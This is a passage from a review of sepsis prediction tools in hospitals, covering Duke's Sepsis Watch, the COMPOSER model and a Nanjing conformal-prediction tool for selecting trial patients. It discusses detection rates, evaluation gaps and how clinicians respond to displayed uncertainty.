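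Practice with decision support tools may reduce the harm that Jabbour and colleagues found. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool, the share of needed treatments left out was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was 2 points higher, and their accuracy recovered fully. The experienced group also included more doctors and older clinicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference. The study was too small to compare the two groups formally.

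## What has reached the bedside

The Duke sepsis model is the best-documented case of a GP paper leading to a system that hospital staff use. The system, Sepsis Watch, went live in November 2018, but its first live version left out the GP. The nurses who used it saw a colour-coded list of patients with no measure of uncertainty. Duke appears to have published no controlled estimate of the system's effect on treatment or deaths.

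A sepsis tool at a hospital in Nanjing shows staff when a prediction is uncertain, but it uses conformal prediction rather than a GP. On records from American hospitals, it left at least three patients in ten for staff to judge. Its developers have not tested how clinicians respond to it.

### From the wards to the emergency department

Futoma and colleagues expected to deploy their model on the wards as part of a randomised trial. Duke instead began in the emergency department, because 68% of sepsis cases arose within 24 hours of a patient's arrival there. The model is the best-known system to come out of this research, but it is not an intensive care tool. It follows patients only until they go home, die or move to intensive care. The team did not train it to detect sepsis in intensive care, and its training data counted patients who developed sepsis there as not having it.

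*Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* reports how many cases the model would catch early if staff accepted three alarms an hour, or 72 a day, on admissions held back from the training period. These admissions had 17.9 sepsis cases a day. SIRS is a count of abnormal vital signs and white cell results, and qSOFA is a short bedside version of SOFA.

| Method | Cases caught early per day | Share of cases caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
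|---|---|---|---|
| GP and recurrent network | 10.5 | 59% | 15% |
| Random forest | 10.1 | 56% | 14% |
| Cox regression | 9.5 | 53% | 13% |
| Logistic regression | 8.0 | 45% | 11% |
| SIRS | 5.8 | 32% | 8% |
| NEWS | 3.0 | 17% | 4% |
| qSOFA | 2.2 | 12% | 3% |

In the later test, about one alarm in seven was correct, compared with nearly two in three in the original paper, although the original paper set its cut-off to catch more cases. The later test also scored patients throughout their stay, which is closer to live use.

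The GP model's advantage over the random forest was also small in practice. Its AUROC was 0.88 against 0.836, but at three alarms an hour it caught 0.4 more cases a day. The researchers credit the gain to the GP's estimates of missing values. They did not test the network without the GP, so it is unclear whether those estimates caused the gain.

The researchers attribute the higher AUROC in the 2018 cohort to its many low-risk visitors, so it does not mean that the model improved. In that cohort, 6.4% of visitors had sepsis, compared with 19.0% of the earlier admissions.

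At three alarms an hour, the model detected sepsis a median of 5 hours in advance, but there is less time for a warning with emergency patients. Among the 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018, half met the criteria within 1.9 hours of arriving. In the validation study, the first score came after one hour, so for half of these patients the model could have given at most about an hour's warning.

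### Red and black cards

Duke ran the system silently on live data for three months before staff used it. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the first version used the recurrent network without the GP, "with minimal reduction in performance". The team describes this as a trade-off between performance and engineering effort, but does not quantify the reduction or report whether a later version restored the GP. Other accounts, including an abstract by Sendak and others at Duke, describe the system as a network combined with a GP, so readers could easily assume that the live version of Sepsis Watch used one.

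The small loss is surprising because the original paper found a clear gain from the GP. The loss may be small because the later network also received flags for missing values, which could have given it some of the same information.

The users are nurses on the rapid response team, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. One nurse per shift carries a tablet with the Sepsis Watch application. Black cards mark patients who already meet the sepsis criteria, and red cards mark patients whose predicted risk is high. The software updates the risk every hour and checks the criteria every five minutes. The application shows the risk score with the patient's vital signs and other relevant information. None of Duke's descriptions mentions a range, a confidence level or any other measure of uncertainty.

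The nurse phones the emergency physician about every patient with a red or black card. A patient moves to the treatment list only after the attending physician reviews the case and confirms that treatment is needed.

The original model would not have given the nurses a measure of uncertainty either, because it averages the risks from ten draws into one score. Suppose all ten draws put one patient's risk at about 30%, while for another patient, who has had no blood tests, five draws put it at 5% and five at 55%. Both patients score 30%, so their cards have the same colour, and the nurse cannot tell which patient's risk a lactate test would help to clarify.

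The average is enough for deciding whether to phone the physician, but not for choosing between phoning now and ordering a test first. Sepsis Watch is therefore no evidence that a GP's uncertainty helps with bedside decisions. At most, the uncertainty could have made the score slightly more accurate, and the first live version did not use a GP. Duke handled doubtful cases by having a physician review every flagged patient.

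Clinical leaders agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour and reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the threshold. The actual volume was much lower. In a department with about 200 visits a day, about 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria, which are a fixed rule, and the neural network rated about 7 as high risk. The rule therefore produced roughly two thirds of the flags. Any benefit of Sepsis Watch could come from the rule, the nurse's phone call, the list that tracks each patient's treatment or the neural network.

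### Effects on treatment and deaths

Duke University measures treatment by compliance with a "bundle" of steps for sepsis, which includes taking a blood culture, measuring lactate and giving antibiotics within three hours. The registry entry for its trial, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the trial as completed, with 32,003 patients in one group and no blinding. The entry contains no results.

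The team considered randomising but chose a before-and-after comparison, partly because a small group of trained nurses would have carried the new habits over to the comparison patients. Bundle compliance is the primary outcome and death in hospital is a secondary one. An undated page from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, describes the evaluation of clinical outcomes as still under way.

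Two claims of a benefit have circulated in the meantime, and neither is good evidence:

- A 2025 review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits Sepsis Watch with improving compliance and cites 62% for antibiotics and 90% for blood cultures. Those are Duke's figures from before the launch, when 51% of patients had all three steps in time.
- HIMSS, a health technology association, credits the programme with a 31% fall in sepsis mortality, without naming a study, a period or a method.

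Even an accurate 31% fall could be misleading. Duke's definition of sepsis requires a blood culture order, so a system that prompts more cultures also increases the number of patients who count as having sepsis. Before the launch, 122 of the 1,377 patients with sepsis died, or 8.9%. If extra cultures had added 620 patients with milder illness, all of whom survived, mortality would have fallen by 31% with the same 122 deaths.

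The evidence is better for a different deep learning model, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* (2024) compared two emergency departments before and after they adopted it. Afterwards, bundle compliance was 5.0 percentage points higher and in-hospital sepsis mortality was 1.9 points lower. The researchers believed this was the first link between live use of a deep learning model and better outcomes for patients with sepsis, although Sepsis Watch had by then been running for more than five years. A before-and-after study cannot rule out the effects of other changes in care, but patients received antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where nurses reported alerting a doctor, which is a plausible way the model could have reduced deaths.

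### Sepsis Watch in 2025 and 2026

Duke extended the system to the emergency departments of two community hospitals in June 2019 and licensed the model to the company Cohere Med. Named inventors of the model helped write the validation study, so the 2025 test in Ohio by Valan and colleagues, described earlier, matters more than another result from Duke would.

Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (October 2025) reported that Sepsis Watch was among about a dozen Duke models on the marketplace of a new company, Vega Health. Mark Sendak, who helped build the system at Duke, co-founded the company. In *Meet the CEO and co-founder of Vega Health, Dr. Mark Sendak*, an interview published by the company's investor, Bessemer Venture Partners, he says the system has run continuously at Duke-affiliated hospitals for nearly a decade, though at most about eight years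 have passed since its launch.

Duke has built a separate model for general deterioration in adults. An April 2026 update from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that the model went live in May 2025 and was spreading across the health system.

Retraining a model after long use creates a problem. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never meets the sepsis criteria, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. A model retrained on such records would learn to predict lower risks for similar patients. The Duke team acknowledges this problem and leaves it to future work.

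### A tool that displays uncertainty

*Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for choosing patients for drug trials. Patients who die or recover within two days have little time to benefit from a new drug, so including them makes a real effect harder to detect. The tool uses data from the first 24 hours of sepsis to predict whether a patient will die, recover (come off drugs that raise blood pressure) or remain ill over the next 48 hours. Trials would mainly enroll the patients predicted to remain ill.

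The researchers trained a gradient boosting model on 9,135 patients in MIMIC-IV and tested it on 3,743 in eICU. The AUROC for persistent illness was 0.807 in MIMIC-IV and 0.696 in eICU. They then used conformal prediction, with a separate cut-off for each course of illness, to give each patient a set of possible courses. A single course counts as a definite prediction, while patients with two or three possible courses are classed as ambiguous and referred to a clinician for review.

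The table shows results for 914 held-out Boston patients (internal) and for eICU (external). The mixed setting uses 85% confidence for recovery and 75% for the other two courses.

| Confidence level | Ambiguous, internal | Ambiguous, external | Wrong, internal | Wrong, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51.2% | 74.3% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| 85% | 33.6% | 53.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| 80% | 18.1% | 32.6% | 18.8% | 27.1% |
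| 75% | 7.1% | 15.9% | 23.0% | 34.3% |
| Mixed | 17.3% | 31.1% | 17.8% | 24.8% |
| Most likely course only | none | none | 24.6% | 35.9% |

More patients had ambiguous predictions in the unfamiliar hospitals at every setting, as they should. At 75% confidence, at most 25% of the sets should miss the true course, but 34.3% still did there. At 90% confidence, the error rate stayed close to its limit, but the sets were hardly useful. Only 28 of the 1,283 eICU patients with persistent illness had a definite and correct prediction.

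The review workload would be larger than the table shows, because the "ambiguous" columns appear to include only sets that contained the patient's true course. If a patient with the set "rapid death or persistent illness" recovered, the set seems to count as wrong, although that patient would also have gone to a clinician for review. In the mixed setting, the share of patients sent for review therefore lies between 17% and 35% internally and between 31% and 56% externally.

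The paper's main claim is that the mixed setting cut errors by 27.6% internally and 30.7% externally. Some reduction is inevitable when a model makes fewer definite predictions. In eICU, errors fell by 412, from 1,342 to 930, but withholding predictions for the same number of patients at random would have removed about 417. In Boston, the method removed 62 errors, compared with about 39 expected by chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, because reviewers would also have seen some of the patients whom the table counts as wrong. But the published counts don't show that the sets picked out the doubtful patients in new hospitals.

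The researchers also argue that reviewing ambiguous patients would lead to more candidates for a trial. Of the 496 eICU patients whose set was "rapid death or persistent illness", 351 (71%) had persistent illness. These counts again leave out patients who recovered, so a reviewer would find a lower share with persistent illness.

An ambiguous set also does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, as a GP with a reliable latent variance could.

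Zhongda Hospital in Nanjing has installed the tool as a web page connected to its patient records. A clinician selects a patient and sees the readings and a risk for each course. The clinician then enters a confidence level, and the page displays the set. If the set is ambiguous, the clinician can click a button to return to the full record. The researchers warn that too many ambiguous results would be unmanageable, and they have not yet tested the page on new patients.

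### How clinicians respond

Neither the Duke papers nor the Nanjing study measured whether displaying uncertainty changes what clinicians do. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues comes closest, but it withheld predictions rather than showing a range or list of possibilities. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. A set such as "rapid death or persistent illness" is harder to misread in this way because it lists the outcomes that remain possible. It might cause other errors, such as more attention to the first outcome listed.

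In Duke's interviews with staff, hospital leaders and managers responded to numbers and statistical trends, whereas individual patient cases mattered more to frontline clinicians. A display may therefore help a nurse more by noting that a patient's lactate is missing and could change the score than by showing an interval around the risk. An experiment could test this by giving clinicians the same cases with the risk alone, with an interval or with such a note, and counting the tests and treatments they order.
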